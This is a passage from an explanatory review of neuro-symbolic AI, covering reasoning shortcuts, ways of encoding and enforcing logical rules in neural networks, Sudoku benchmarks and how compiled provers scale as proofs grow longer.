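Most neuro-symbolic systems can't report that they are unsure what a symbol means when the data don't settle it, because they predict each symbol independently of the others. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) give the example of two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and a label that is 1 if the digits differ. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout leaves every label correct. They trained a system of this kind 20 times. All 20 runs learned to predict the labels, but 11 swapped the digits and were highly confident in their readings.

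A pair with different digits could be (0, 1) or (1, 0), and a system that can't tell which should give each a probability of 0.5. If it predicts the digits independently, it can only be undecided about both by giving each digit a 0.5 chance of being 1. All four combinations then have probability 0.25, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the correct label has a probability of only 0.5. The system therefore can't be confident about the label while remaining uncertain about the digits. Because training rewards correct labels, it becomes confident about both.

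Van Krieken and colleagues prove that systems with independent predictions can represent this kind of uncertainty only in extremely rare cases. They also built a network with one output for each of the four combinations and trained it to spread its probability evenly over those that fit the label. The network learned the labels and gave each of the two possible readings a probability of 0.5. However, the number of combinations doubles with every additional yes-or-no symbol, and many probabilistic calculations rely on independence to be fast.

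Marra and colleagues object to treating this as a limit of the whole field, since independence is a modelling choice. A DeepProbLog programmer could add a hidden fact, "the digits are swapped", with probability 0.5, and make both readings depend on it. Van Krieken and colleagues agree that such languages can express the dependence, but point out that the fixed programs in standard benchmarks don't include such facts.

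### What it costs to fix the symbols

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols, but this is expensive, and a few labels may not be enough. A flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get others wrong. The real driving dataset behind the pedestrian example has 21 yes-or-no symbols, which allow about two million combinations.

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) get much more from each label. Their network turns an image into a vector and compares it with each symbol's prototype, which is the average vector of that symbol's labelled examples. The closer the image's vector is to a prototype, the higher that symbol's probability. If 3 and 8 are the only candidates and the squared distances to their prototypes are 1 and 2, the probability of a 3 is 0.73.

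The distances also affect how the rules train the network. In one of the paper's examples, an image of a dog lies close to the "dog" prototype and far from "shark". The training signal is about 2.0 for dog, 0.3 for cat, 0.25 for duck and 0.0005 for shark. In an ordinary network with the same rules, it would be about 1.0 for all four. Training is therefore much less likely to make the network classify a dog as a shark just because that would satisfy a rule.

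With one labelled example per symbol, DeepProbLog's symbol score rose from 4% to 96% on the even–odd digit task and from 25% to 94% on the shape task. This prototype method relies on images of the same symbol forming a cluster, which is more plausible for digits than for crowded streets. It also improved the symbols on real driving images, but *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* reports that neither prototypes nor full symbol labels removed every shortcut there.

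Designers can also change the rules, for example by adding that red and green lights never appear together. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights will then break this rule whenever a pedestrian appears beside a green light. But the method requires a suitable rule, and there is none for addition.

Another option is to train on several tasks that share the same symbols. The introduction recommends pairing addition with multiplication and states that, for the two training pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2, only the correct reading then fits. This is wrong, because reading 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 2 and 2 as 3 gives the same sums and products. The error shows that even people looking for shortcuts can easily miss one. A third task, deciding whether the first digit is larger than the second, would rule out the swap.

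Some remedies need no labels. One is to have the system redraw the image from its symbols. This stops it from using one symbol for two different digits but not from swapping the symbols for two digits, and it is impractical for street scenes. Another is to process each object separately. This reduces the number of shortcuts from 15 to one in the task with a 0 or a 1 in each image, but in a photograph the system first has to find the objects.

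If some shortcuts remain, an ensemble can reveal them. The bears method trains several networks and encourages them to interpret the symbols differently. One network might report pedestrians as red lights and another might report red lights as pedestrians, while all of them agree on green lights. Their average is then uncertain about exactly the symbols that the data don't settle, so people can focus their labelling on those. Five to ten networks are enough in practice, but each one adds to the computation needed for training.

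Designers can look for shortcuts before training. The benchmark by Bortolotti and colleagues includes a program that counts the mappings consistent with the rules and the data. For a rule that combines three yes-or-no symbols by "exclusive or", it counts 24 mappings, including the correct one, when the data are complete, and 192 with only one example.

Larger tasks are harder to check for shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases, although a shortcut is easy to verify once found. Counting shortcuts is #P-complete, and finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. Testing every swap of two symbols can miss shortcuts, because the paper constructs a task in which no such swap produces one but a longer rotation of the symbols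 does.

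## What knowledge can each design take in, and will its outputs obey it?

The rules in the film example suit most neuro-symbolic systems because each one links a few facts to a conclusion. Other knowledge is harder to fit in. Suppose a film club wants to know which members are linked through friends of friends, however long the chain:

```
connected(X, Y)  if  friends(X, Y)
connected(X, Y)  if  friends(X, Z) and connected(Z, Y)
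```

The second rule is recursive, meaning that its conclusion also appears among its conditions. This lets two lines cover chains of any length.

### Which rules fit

A wired network has no variables, so every pair of members needs its own neuron and every triple needs its own copy of the second rule. A club of 100 has 10,000 pairs and a million triples, and one new member adds 201 neurons and 30,301 copies. KBANN can't accept these copies because they form cycles. If Alice and Bob are friends, Alice's connection to Carol depends on Bob's connection to Carol, which depends on Alice's. C-IL2P can handle the cycles because its return connections feed each round of conclusions into the next.

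TensorLog stores all the friendships in one matrix $M$ and unrolls the recursion to a fixed depth. With a depth of 3, it computes $M+M^2+M^3$, so it finds chains of up to three friendships but gives a score of 0 to two people whose only link is a chain of four. Feldstein and colleagues also note that TensorLog lacks function symbols, so a rule can't compute A + B, and that its predicates can have at most two arguments. "Alice recommended Star Trek to Bob" needs three, so the programmer has to invent a constant for the recommendation and attach Alice, the film and Bob to it with three separate facts.

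Logic Tensor Networks accept any first-order formula, including ones that no chain of conditions can express, such as "every member has a friend or writes reviews". They also accept both rules about connections, but they don't treat them as a complete definition. A logic program does, so two people are connected only if the rules prove it. In a Logic Tensor Network, a predicate that returns 1 for every pair of people satisfies both rules perfectly, because an "if" rule never fails when its conclusion is true. To exclude that predicate, the user would have to add examples of unconnected people or further formulas.

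The rules a composite system can take in depend on its attached reasoner. DeepProbLog accepts both rules as written, and so does Scallop, a similar framework based on the database language Datalog. Feldstein and colleagues conclude that the logic in composite systems is generally not limited. The design itself imposes no limit, but some systems built on it do. The semantic loss works on formulas without variables, so it would need the same million copies as a wired network. DL2 adds arithmetic but has no relations or quantifiers.

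A richer language also has drawbacks. Ferrante, Forti and Soldani (2026), in *An Overview of Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks for Software Development*, reviewed nine frameworks and found that none does best on all three of faithfulness to the logic, ease of gradient training and scalability. Answer set programming, for example, keeps the meaning of the rules but requires grounding and search. Even in Scallop, some recursive rules may never terminate.

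### Changing a rule after deployment

Suppose the film club's system is already running when its engineers notice that friends share tastes in science fiction but not in comedy. The friendship rule needs another condition:

```
likes(Y, F)  if  friends(X, Y) and likes(X, F) and scifi(F)
```

In an untrained KBANN network, this is a simple edit. Each ground version of the rule gets a third premise with weight 4, and its threshold rises from 6 to 10. But in the earlier example, training had changed the first two weights to 6.5 and 2.5. The same edit to that trained neuron gives these outputs:

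| Friends | Alice likes it | Science fiction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.62 |

The new condition works, since the neuron is off for a comedy. But the neuron still switches on for a science fiction film that Alice dislikes, which breaks both the old rule and the new one. To get a network that starts from the corrected rule, the engineers have to rebuild and retrain it. Alternatively, they can extract rules from the trained network, edit them and recompile, but any errors from the extraction may carry over.

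In TensorLog, the programmer changes the rule and recompiles the affected function. The new function multiplies Bob's scores, entry by entry, by a vector with a 1 for each science fiction film and a 0 for everything else. Feldstein and colleagues point out that TensorLog can't take in new knowledge while it is running, so the change requires a restart. The learned weights carry over and may still reflect the old mistake. If the old rule kept recommending comedies that Bob disliked, training may have lowered the weight of his friendship with Alice from 0.9 to 0.5. After the correction, Star Trek would then score 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 instead of 0.63, until further training raises the weight again.

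With indirect supervision, the engineers only need to edit one line of the logic program, but the network that reads the reviews may also have learned from the wrong rule. Suppose Alice praises a comedy, the network gives a probability of 0.7 that she likes it, and the label is that Bob doesn't like it. If they are certain to be friends, the old rule implies that Alice didn't like it either. The label then has a probability of 0.3, and training lowers the 0.7. After many such examples, the network classifies enthusiastic reviews of comedies as negative, and correcting the rule won't change this unless the engineers also retrain the network.

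A wrong rule does more harm the more firmly the system applies it. Training could repair KBANN's faulty promoter rules because nothing protected them from change, but a system that can correct bad rules this way can also abandon good ones. A reasoner that produces the final answer applies a wrong rule every time. Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly strict constraints can lower performance and push a system's solutions away from the data.

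### Tight integration and easy integration

Feldstein and colleagues say that monolithic systems integrate knowledge more tightly, because the rules enter every step of the network's computation. They find knowledge easier to integrate in composite systems, where the engineer writes the rules separately in a form close to natural language, but it is hard to tell how much of this knowledge the network absorbs. Integration could be both tight and easy, or neither, because tightness concerns where a rule acts rather than how much work the engineer does.

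*Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025) gives some evidence about ease of use by comparing the same four tasks programmed in DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS. DomiKnowS represents knowledge as a graph of concepts with constraints on them. All three systems are composite, so the comparison shows which parts of using them take work, but not whether they are easier to use than monolithic systems.

Adding two handwritten digits takes one rule in either DeepProbLog or Scallop, because both can do arithmetic. In DomiKnowS, *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* uses ordinary Python code to list the digit pairs for every possible sum. Further constraints require each image to have exactly one digit and each pair of images exactly one sum.

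In another task, the system receives two lists of six numbers and must decide whether a combination of conditions holds. For example, the first list might have to sum to more than 0 and the first numbers of both lists have the same sign. Each list has two possible conditions, and the lists have two possible relations to each other, making eight combinations. DeepProbLog needed a separate definition for each. DomiKnowS also needed all eight in its graph, with the relevant one switched on for each question. Scallop needed only one general rule, but the programmer had to connect it by hand to the right network outputs.

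The frameworks also differ in where they accept labels. DomiKnowS can train any concept on its own labels, alongside the final answer. In a task about people and workplaces, DeepProbLog couldn't handle two questions at once, so it had to train on a single question that joined them with "and".

Much of the work had little to do with logic. For DeepProbLog, the programmer had to write code to turn the raw data into logical queries. The researchers conclude that most frameworks leave users to connect the data, network and symbols themselves, and that this discourages adoption.

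The researchers also measured training time, in milliseconds per example:

| Framework | Digit sums | Shapes in images | People and workplaces | Number lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 5.84 | 755.13 | 20.74 | 5.54 |
| Scallop | 6.50 | 13.17 | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| DomiKnowS | 37.72 | 81.02 | 14.86 | 77.46 |

DeepProbLog was the fastest on digit sums, but took 57 times as long as Scallop to learn to detect whether an image contains a red shape above a blue circle. Both systems use indirect supervision, so a general conclusion about that design would miss a large difference between them.

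The state of the software also matters. Ferrante and colleagues found 19 general-purpose frameworks, but only nine were documented well enough for an outside developer to install them and run an example. When they checked, NeurASP's code had last changed in October 2023, and the code of PYLON, which turns Python constraints into training penalties, had last changed in December 2021.

### Encouraging and enforcing

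Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging a system to follow a rule from enforcing the rule. A training penalty only encourages compliance, so the network trained with the semantic loss still predicted some invalid grid paths.

Feldstein and colleagues nevertheless recommend such penalties for safety-critical uses like autonomous driving, arguing that these frameworks check every output against the constraints. But the check normally happens only during training, and they acknowledge elsewhere that nobody has proved a guarantee for this kind of system. Their analysis supports indirect supervision instead, which can give guarantees because the reasoner produces the output.

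Monolithic systems don't automatically enforce their rules either. Feldstein and colleagues say that these systems generally offer no guarantees, with two exceptions, CILP++ and Tran's Boltzmann machines. These are exceptions only because the initial network represents the rules faithfully, and training can still change that network.

A constraint layer enforces rules inside a network. For example, a car must stop at a red light, but a network might output 0.8 for "red light" and 0.3 for "stop". A final layer can replace the "stop" output with the larger of the two numbers, 0.8. Whatever cutoff the engineer chooses, the system then can't report a red light without also reporting "stop". The layer has no adjustable weights, so training can't undo the rule. CCN+, one of the frameworks described in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, puts a layer on top of a network to make its outputs comply with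 propositional rules, and adapts the loss so that the network also learns from these rules.

More complicated rules need more than a maximum. Suppose again that Bob will watch exactly one of three films, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. With a cutoff of 0.5, the system would predict two films. A layer built from an arithmetic circuit considers only the worlds that satisfy the rule:

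| Film watched | Network's probability | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.168 | 0.52 |
| Only the second | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.108 | 0.33 |
| Only the third | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.048 | 0.15 |

The layer divides each probability by the total, 0.324, and gives every other world a probability of 0, so its most probable answer, the first film alone, must obey the rule. The semantic loss would compute the same total from the same circuit, but only to penalise the network during training.

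Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026), in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond*, use a circuit in both ways. They compile an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and their possible relations, into the circuit. In their example, only artists can influence artists. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.34 that Dischord Records, a record label, influenced The Smiths. The circuit then gives a probability of 0.66 that the prediction is consistent with the ontology, because the ontology allows only the case in which the label did not influence the band.

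The circuit guarantees consistent predictions when used as a layer, while using it as a penalty allows for an imprecise ontology. Lazzari and colleagues report that their classifiers were more reliable than ordinary networks and DeepProbLog, with competitive or better performance.

These layers suggest that a system doesn't need a separate reasoner to guarantee that its outputs obey the given knowledge. The circuit runs as sums and products inside the network, so the system is monolithic in the survey's sense, at least when it produces an answer. The main limit is still the circuit's size.

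Projection avoids the circuit by moving the network's outputs to the nearest point that satisfies a constraint. If Bob's three outputs must add up to 1, projection moves them to about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.17. They now satisfy the constraint, but all three are below a cutoff of 0.5, so the system would predict no film. Choosing the largest output solves this problem, but in a sudoku, choosing the most probable digit for each cell can still put two 5s in the same row.

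*Casper* (2026) applies projection to sudokus with handwritten digits. One network reads the clues and another completes the board. A projection layer then corrects the probabilities in the completed board, enforcing the rule against duplicates separately in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. With the layer, the accuracy of the board-completing network more than doubled, and the system recovered from almost 95% of the errors in reading the clues. The final board still comes from a separate reasoner, a Prolog program that fills in the cells a third network has blanked out as doubtful.

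### Sudoku with fewer clues

Sudoku is a good test of learned rules because the puzzles can get harder while the rules stay the same. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue from such a test that neural networks need symbolic checks or solvers wherever rules are strict, violations are costly and checking is cheap. Their main figures come from *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024), in which the networks trained on boards with 31 to 42 clues and then also faced boards with 17 to 34. The scores are percentages of boards without a single error:

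| System | 31–42 clues | 17–34 clues |
|---|---|---|
| SATNet | 98.3 | 3.2 |
| Transformer | 98.6 | 5.2 |
| Recurrent relational network | 99.8 | 28.6 |
| IRED | 99.4 | 62.1 |
| AKOrN | 100 | 89.5 |

Like a logic solver, SATNet searches for an assignment that violates as few constraints as possible, but it treats each true-or-false value as a continuous quantity so that gradients can pass through the search. *SATNet* (2019) reports 100% accuracy on 4 × 4 Sudoku boards after only two passes through 9,000 examples. However, SATNet has to learn the constraints from solved boards, and what it learned was almost useless on boards with fewer clues.

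AKOrN uses neurons that rotate and influence one another over many steps. Running it for more steps raised its accuracy on the harder boards from 17% to 52%. It reached 89.5% by running for 128 steps from each of 4,096 random starting points and choosing the result with the lowest "energy", a number that tends to be low when the board is correct. The energy evidently helps, so Kong and colleagues go too far when they argue that extra computation of this kind can't distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one. But a low energy doesn't prove that a board is correct, while a few lines of ordinary code can check the rows, columns and boxes with certainty.

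Other researchers have since tested newer networks on the same harder boards, including in *C-voting* (2026) and *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), so 89.5% may no longer be the best score for a learned solver.

Kong and colleagues contrast these networks with NeurASP, which satisfies all the constraints given the digits it perceived. Its network only reads the clues from an image, and an answer set solver fills in the board by the rules, so this result follows from the design, whatever the number of clues. But if the network reads a 3 as an 8, the solver will either solve the wrong puzzle or find no solution.

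The comparison supports giving a system its rules rather than having it learn them. It is weaker evidence for composite systems over monolithic ones, because all the failing networks had to learn their constraints from examples. A KBANN network or a Logical Neural Network could instead be compiled from the rules of sudoku. If those rules only eliminated impossible digits, the network would probably leave cells blank on a hard board rather than fill them in wrongly.

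Kong and colleagues challenge their critics to find a purely neural system that breaks the rules on fewer than 1% of unfamiliar puzzles. They exclude networks with built-in constraints, which they put in a separate category. They also argue that architecture alone can't guarantee valid solutions to problems like sudoku unless P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. This argument gives a reason to expect that a network with such a guarantee would have to become very large as puzzles grow. It doesn't rule out such a network for 9 × 9 boards.

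### Checking answers before using them

A system can also let a network propose an answer and check it before anyone uses it. Kong and colleagues define the output as

$$\hat y=\begin{cases}f(x)&\text{if } f(x)\text{ satisfies the constraints}\\ s(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the network and $s$ is a solver that always finds a valid answer if there is one. With AKOrN as the network, 89.5% of the harder boards would pass the check and the solver would handle the other 10.5%. Every board that leaves the system is valid, however bad the network is. In a fuller version, the checker first reports the specific error, such as two 5s in row 3, and the network gets a few chances to correct it.

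This arrangement works for Sudoku, but there is little reason to use it there. By Kong and colleagues' figures, a network takes about 10 milliseconds to answer, while a modern solver needs about 42 microseconds for the hardest puzzles, so using the solver alone would be more than 200 times faster. The arrangement makes more sense where solving is slow and checking is fast. One of their other examples is planning a route through 100 stops that each have a time window. An ordinary neural solver produced invalid routes 38.22% of the time, and a system that repeatedly repaired its routes reduced this to 0.03% within ten steps. Without a solver to fall back on, the repair system still couldn't guarantee a valid route.

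The same framework can both encourage outputs to obey constraints and enforce them. DomiKnowS can turn a constraint into a training penalty, and it can also pass the network's predictions to an optimisation program that finds the best answer satisfying all the constraints. An engineer who uses only the penalty has no guarantee that the outputs will obey the constraint, even though the framework includes a separate reasoner.

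For systems that act, Marra and colleagues describe shielding, in which a symbolic component blocks or replaces forbidden actions. A shield for a self-driving car could override "go" whenever the car's network detects a red light or a pedestrian. It can also work during training, so that the car can learn to avoid collisions without having to hit anything. The guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment. If the network misses a pedestrian, the shield won't intervene. The shield may also need to check several moves ahead, because a car that is going too fast can reach a point where every available action breaks a rule. Checking further ahead takes much more computation.

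When a full guarantee is impractical, Marra and colleagues suggest weaker ones, such as a limit on the probability of a violation or a guarantee that holds only under stated operating conditions. They leave open the question of when guarantees for individual components extend to the whole system.

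## What happens to a compiled network as proofs get longer?

The film club's rule about friends of friends needs longer proofs as the chains of friends grow. In a compiled network, a true conclusion may lose truth value along the way, the number of candidate proofs may grow very quickly, or the ground versions of the rules may no longer fit in memory. Feldstein and colleagues call scalability a major issue for all monolithic systems, arguing that proofs can be long and that "recursively mimicking these might lead to exponentially many networks". But the three problems have different causes, and a system can have one without the others.

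### Truth values that fade

Suppose the club writes its rule as "X is connected to Y if X is connected to Z and Z is connected to Y". Both premises can then be conclusions of earlier rules. In KBANN, with weight 4 and threshold 6, a neuron whose two premises both have the value $x$ outputs $\sigma(8x-6)$. If the facts at the bottom are exactly 1, the next three layers give

$$\sigma(8\times 1-6)=0.88,\qquad \sigma(8\times 0.88-6)=0.74,\qquad \sigma(8\times 0.74-6)=0.48$$

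The third conclusion is true, but its value is read as false, and a fourth layer would give 0.10. This calculation uses the formula and initial weights from Towell and Shavlik's paper, but it doesn't appear there. Training could change the result. If one premise of each rule is a given fact, the value falls more slowly and never drops below 0.5.

Larger weights prevent the fading. With a weight of 10, the threshold is 15 and the value stays near 0.99 however many layers there are. By the same calculation, the value settles at a high level only when the weight is above about 7.2. With smaller weights, a true conclusion eventually reads as false.

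But large weights weaken the training signal. The slope of a neuron's output with respect to one premise is weight × output × (1 − output), and the slopes multiply from layer to layer. Over three layers, the product is 0.42 × 0.77 × 1.00 ≈ 0.32 with weight 4 and 0.066 × 0.076 × 0.077 ≈ 0.0004 with weight 10, so the larger weight makes the signal that reaches the bottom layer about 800 times weaker. The same conflict between dependable logic and learning arose in the design of C-IL2P, and it gets worse with every added layer.

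A falling value isn't always a mistake. After three layers of two-premise rules, a conclusion can rest on eight different facts. The table shows its value under several ways of combining premises:

| Method | All facts at 1 | All facts at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| KBANN, weight 4 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| KBANN, weight 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 0.20 |
| Product | 1 | 0.43 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0.90 |

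If the eight facts are independent and each has a probability of 0.9, the conclusion has a probability of only 0.9<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.43. KBANN with weight 10 makes this conclusion nearly certain, while with weight 4 it fails to derive conclusions that are certain.

### Candidate proofs that multiply

The Neural Theorem Prover scores a proof by its weakest match, so the score doesn't fall just because the proof is long. The problem is the search, which has to compare each goal with every fact and rule.

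Rocktäschel and Riedel give the example of 1,000 facts and one rule with two conditions. Each condition can match any of the facts, so there are 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 proof scores, and only the best one receives a gradient. A third condition would raise the total to a billion. If other rules of the same shape could prove the two conditions, each condition would have a million candidate proofs and the pair would have a trillion.

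The original experiments only used proofs up to a depth of 2, which by the paper's definition allows one rule and the facts that meet its conditions. The four databases were small, with 1,158 facts about the locations of countries, 2,565 about relations between nations, 6,529 about medical concepts and 10,686 about kinship. Rocktäschel and Riedel proposed a shortcut that keeps only the best few matches for the first condition. Keeping ten would reduce the million scores to 10,000.

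Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues (2018) went further in *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale* by using nearest-neighbour search to choose facts for each goal. Only the best proof counts, and a match scores lower the farther apart its vectors are, so the most useful fact is the one whose vectors are nearest to the goal's. The search can usually find that fact without checking all the others. With this method they trained the prover on 112,581 facts from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, which is more than ten times the size of the largest earlier set. The prover classified 65.7% of the test facts correctly, compared with 68.3% for a simple network without rules.

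Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language*, also limited the search to the nearest rules. They found that the original prover ran out of memory on databases a fraction of the size of WordNet. Their version, the Greedy Neural Theorem Prover, learned from 91,638 facts about 9,738 people, places and other things. They then tested how often it ranked the right answer among its top three when completing a missing fact. For facts that follow from rules, it did so 98.2% of the time, compared with at most 92.3% for three networks without rules. For the remaining facts, it did so 33.7% of the time, compared with 37.0% for the best of those networks.

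The 2019 paper also corrects an evaluation error that had inflated some of the original prover's published results. On the kinship data, the prover's mean reciprocal rank (an average that counts 1 for a right answer in first place, 1/2 for second place, and so on) fell from 0.60 to 0.35. The 2018 paper had used the inflated figures for comparison.

The methods in both papers made it possible to use larger databases, but neither paper offers much evidence about longer proofs. Each sample explanation for WordNet in the 2019 paper uses one rule and one fact. For example, the Congo is part of Africa because Africa has the Congo as a part.

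*Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* tests longer chains. Its prover generates a few rules for each goal instead of trying them all. On the data about nations, it generated two rules per goal, while the original prover had to try 60. A full tree of two-condition rules three levels deep involves seven choices of rule. With 20 rules per choice, there are 20<sup>7</sup> = 1.28 billion combinations, and with two rules there are only 128. But the number of choices still grows exponentially with depth. At five levels there are 31 choices, and even two rules per choice give over two billion combinations.

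The test used puzzles about invented families. The prover trained on chains of two to four known relationships, such as "Ann is Bob's sister" and "Bob is Carol's father". It then had to work out how the people at the two ends of a chain were related, for chains of up to ten relationships. If each rule combines two relationships, a chain of ten takes nine rule applications and a proof depth between four and nine, depending on the order in which the relationships are combined. Most ordinary networks did well on chains slightly longer than those they had trained on, but got worse quickly as the chains grew, while the prover was significantly more accurate. The LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, came surprisingly close to the prover.

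The same experiments showed a drawback of nearest-neighbour selection. The rule-generating prover reached almost perfect accuracy on its training data in under 300 steps, but the Greedy Neural Theorem Prover never did. According to the paper, this is likely because its hard selection of the nearest rules is difficult to train by gradient descent. A rule that isn't selected gets no gradient, even if it is the right one.

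### A billion versions of one rule

The amount of computation in Logic Tensor Networks depends directly on how many variables a rule has. The number of steps in a proof has no direct effect, because the networks don't search for proofs. The rule "if X is an ancestor of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is an ancestor of Z" has three variables, so with 1,000 people it has a billion ground versions. At four bytes each, a grid of their truth values takes 4 gigabytes, and training needs several.

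The framework partly solves this problem. Its variables stand for lists of objects, so a user can evaluate the rule for 100 people at a time, which requires a million ground versions. But each training step then enforces the rule only for those people, and a long chain of ancestors may include people outside that group.

Even when every ground version fits, the conclusions can be wrong. In *On the Capabilities of Logic Tensor Networks for Deductive Reasoning*, Bianchi and Hitzler (2019) tested the framework on two problems that an ordinary reasoner solves perfectly. One used a hierarchy of 25 classes, such as cats, felines and animals. They supplied each class's immediate parent and three rules: subclasses of subclasses are subclasses, nothing is a subclass of itself, and two classes can't be subclasses of each other.

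The best network satisfied its formulas to degree 0.99, but its F1 score was only 0.64 over all pairs of classes, and 0.51 when Bianchi and Hitzler left out the links they had supplied. It found 55 of the 81 true subclass relations, such as that cats are animals, and added 36 false ones, such as that cats are birds.

The other problem involved a family of 17 people with 22 parent–child links. The network had to learn who was whose ancestor from these links and six rules, with no examples of ancestors. Its F1 score was 0.77 overall and 0.62 for ancestors further back than parents. It identified 22 of these more distant ancestors correctly and added 25 false ones.

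Bianchi and Hitzler then added two rules: a parent's parent is an ancestor, and an ancestor's ancestor is an ancestor. A logic program would draw the same conclusions with or without these rules, but in the network they raised precision (the share of predicted ancestors that were correct) by 0.19 for the more distant relations. The network seems to benefit from being given the result of a chain directly instead of having to combine the steps.

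The study gives limited evidence about proof length because it separates given or one-step conclusions from all the rest, but doesn't report how accuracy changes from two steps to three or four. Some of the errors also have a cause other than proof length. "Cats are birds" doesn't break any of the three rules on its own, so a network can satisfy the formulas almost perfectly and still classify it as true.

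### Choosing the depth in advance

A compiled function has a fixed sequence of operations, but the length of a chain of friends depends on the data. TensorLog therefore unrolls a recursive rule into copies of itself, down to a depth that someone has to choose. Feldstein and colleagues describe this as a commitment, often a permanent one, to certain reasoning steps or a certain proof depth. If the depth is too small, the network misses longer chains, and if it is too large, every question takes unnecessary work.

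How much computation extra depth adds depends on how the programmer writes the rule. If the rule is "X is connected to Y if X has a friend who is connected to Y", each extra level adds one matrix product, so chains of up to eight friendships take eight products. The version with two "connected" conditions needs two copies of itself at every level. It reaches eight friendships with only three levels of copies, but takes 15 products. The number of products grows exponentially with depth, but only by about two for each friendship added to the maximum chain length.

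### Repeating a step until nothing changes

A system can run the same operation repeatedly instead of making copies. C-IL2P does this through its return connections. Tensor Logic, which the computer scientist Pedro Domingos proposed in 2025, applies this idea to matrices. Shah and Zadrozny (2026) built and tested a version of it in *Implementing Tensor Logic*.

Let $P$ be a matrix with a 1 wherever one person is a parent of another, and let $A$ hold the ancestor links found so far. At the start, $A$ equals $P$. Each round then computes

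$$A_{\text{new}}=H(A+A\,P)$$

The product $AP$ extends every known ancestor link by one generation. An entry may exceed 1 if several routes connect two people, so the step function $H$ turns every positive number into 1 and leaves 0 unchanged. Suppose Alice is Bob's parent, Bob is Carol's and Carol is Dave's. The first round adds Alice as Carol's ancestor and Bob as Dave's. The second adds Alice as Dave's ancestor. The third adds nothing, so the program has reached a fixed point and stops.

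The programmer doesn't have to choose a depth, and the step function restores exact truth values after every round, so they can't fade. But the step function has no useful slope for training. Shah and Zadrozny suggest a common workaround, the straight-through estimator, which computes the answer with the step function but substitutes a usable slope during training.

They ran the program on family relations from the Bible, with 1,972 people and 1,727 parent–child links. It stopped after 74 rounds, having found 33,945 ancestor links. One more round added nothing, and nobody was their own ancestor. This is a far longer chain of reasoning than in any of the experiments above, and the result is exact. However, the calculation took 163 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, although the problem is small for ordinary database software, so the experiment doesn't show that the method is fast.

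Most of the work comes from the ground versions of the rule, one for each combination of three people. There are 1,972<sup>3</sup>, or about 7.7 billion, of these, and multiplying full matrices goes through all of them in every round. But the program stores only the resulting pairs, about 3.9 million numbers. Matrix multiplication therefore solves the memory problem of Logic Tensor Networks for this rule, but it doesn't reduce the computation. Software that skips the zeros would do much less work, since very few pairs of people are related. The program could also use $A+AA$ in place of $A+AP$, which would double the reach of the links in each round and find them all in only about seven rounds.

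Tensor Logic can also reason with learned vectors, which takes less space and can generalise to facts nobody recorded. Shah and Zadrozny tested this method on much shorter chains. In one experiment, the system learned each country's capital and region. It then had to combine these two relations to name the region of a capital, and it answered all seven listed examples correctly.

A larger experiment used 14,541 entities and 237 relations from Freebase, a general database of facts. Each entity had a vector of 256 numbers, and each relation had a 256 × 256 matrix built from those vectors. The researchers chose 1,000 pairs of entities connected by both a direct link and a two-step path, removed the direct links from the training data and multiplied the matrices for the two steps. The right entity ranked first in 24% of cases and in the top ten in 52%.

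These figures somewhat understate the quality of the reasoning, because a two-step path can lead to several entities and only one counts as correct. But the vectors also introduce errors. With so many entities in 256 dimensions, the vectors have to overlap, and a random pair typically overlaps by about 0.06 on a scale where identical vectors score 1. Each multiplication therefore mixes in small amounts of unrelated facts, which the next one carries forward. Nobody has yet shown that this version can handle close to 74 steps.

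### Does the number of networks grow exponentially?

The survey's warning fits the Neural Theorem Prover well. Minervini and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the number of nodes in its computation grows exponentially. Later versions reduce this growth but do not eliminate it. The warning also fits TensorLog when a rule has two recursive conditions, if one measures growth by the number of levels rather than the length of the chain.

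In the other systems, longer proofs don't require a larger network. C-IL2P and Logical Neural Networks use the same neurons in every pass, so a longer proof takes more passes but no extra neurons. In Logic Tensor Networks, the number of ground versions depends on the objects and variables, not on the length of the proof. Tensor Logic keeps one matrix per relation. Shah and Zadrozny point out that Datalog, the kind of logic they tested, needs only polynomial time. For a fixed set of rules, doubling the number of people multiplies the work by a constant factor.

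Polynomial growth can still be too much, as the billion ground versions show. Ebrahimi, Eberhart and colleagues conclude in *Towards Bridging the Neuro-Symbolic Gap* that earlier attempts to run first-order logic on standard neural networks could not, by design, scale beyond toy examples. Tensor Logic's exact version avoids exponential growth partly because it records only whether at least one proof exists. Computing exact probabilities can still take exponential time in either design.

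## Why does a separate reasoner slow training, and how far has this been overcome?

Under indirect supervision, a system such as DeepProbLog finds the explanation set for a labelled answer, compiles it into an arithmetic circuit, and runs the circuit in both directions to train the network. The system can reuse a circuit as long as the rules and the label stay the same, but it has to run one at every training step.

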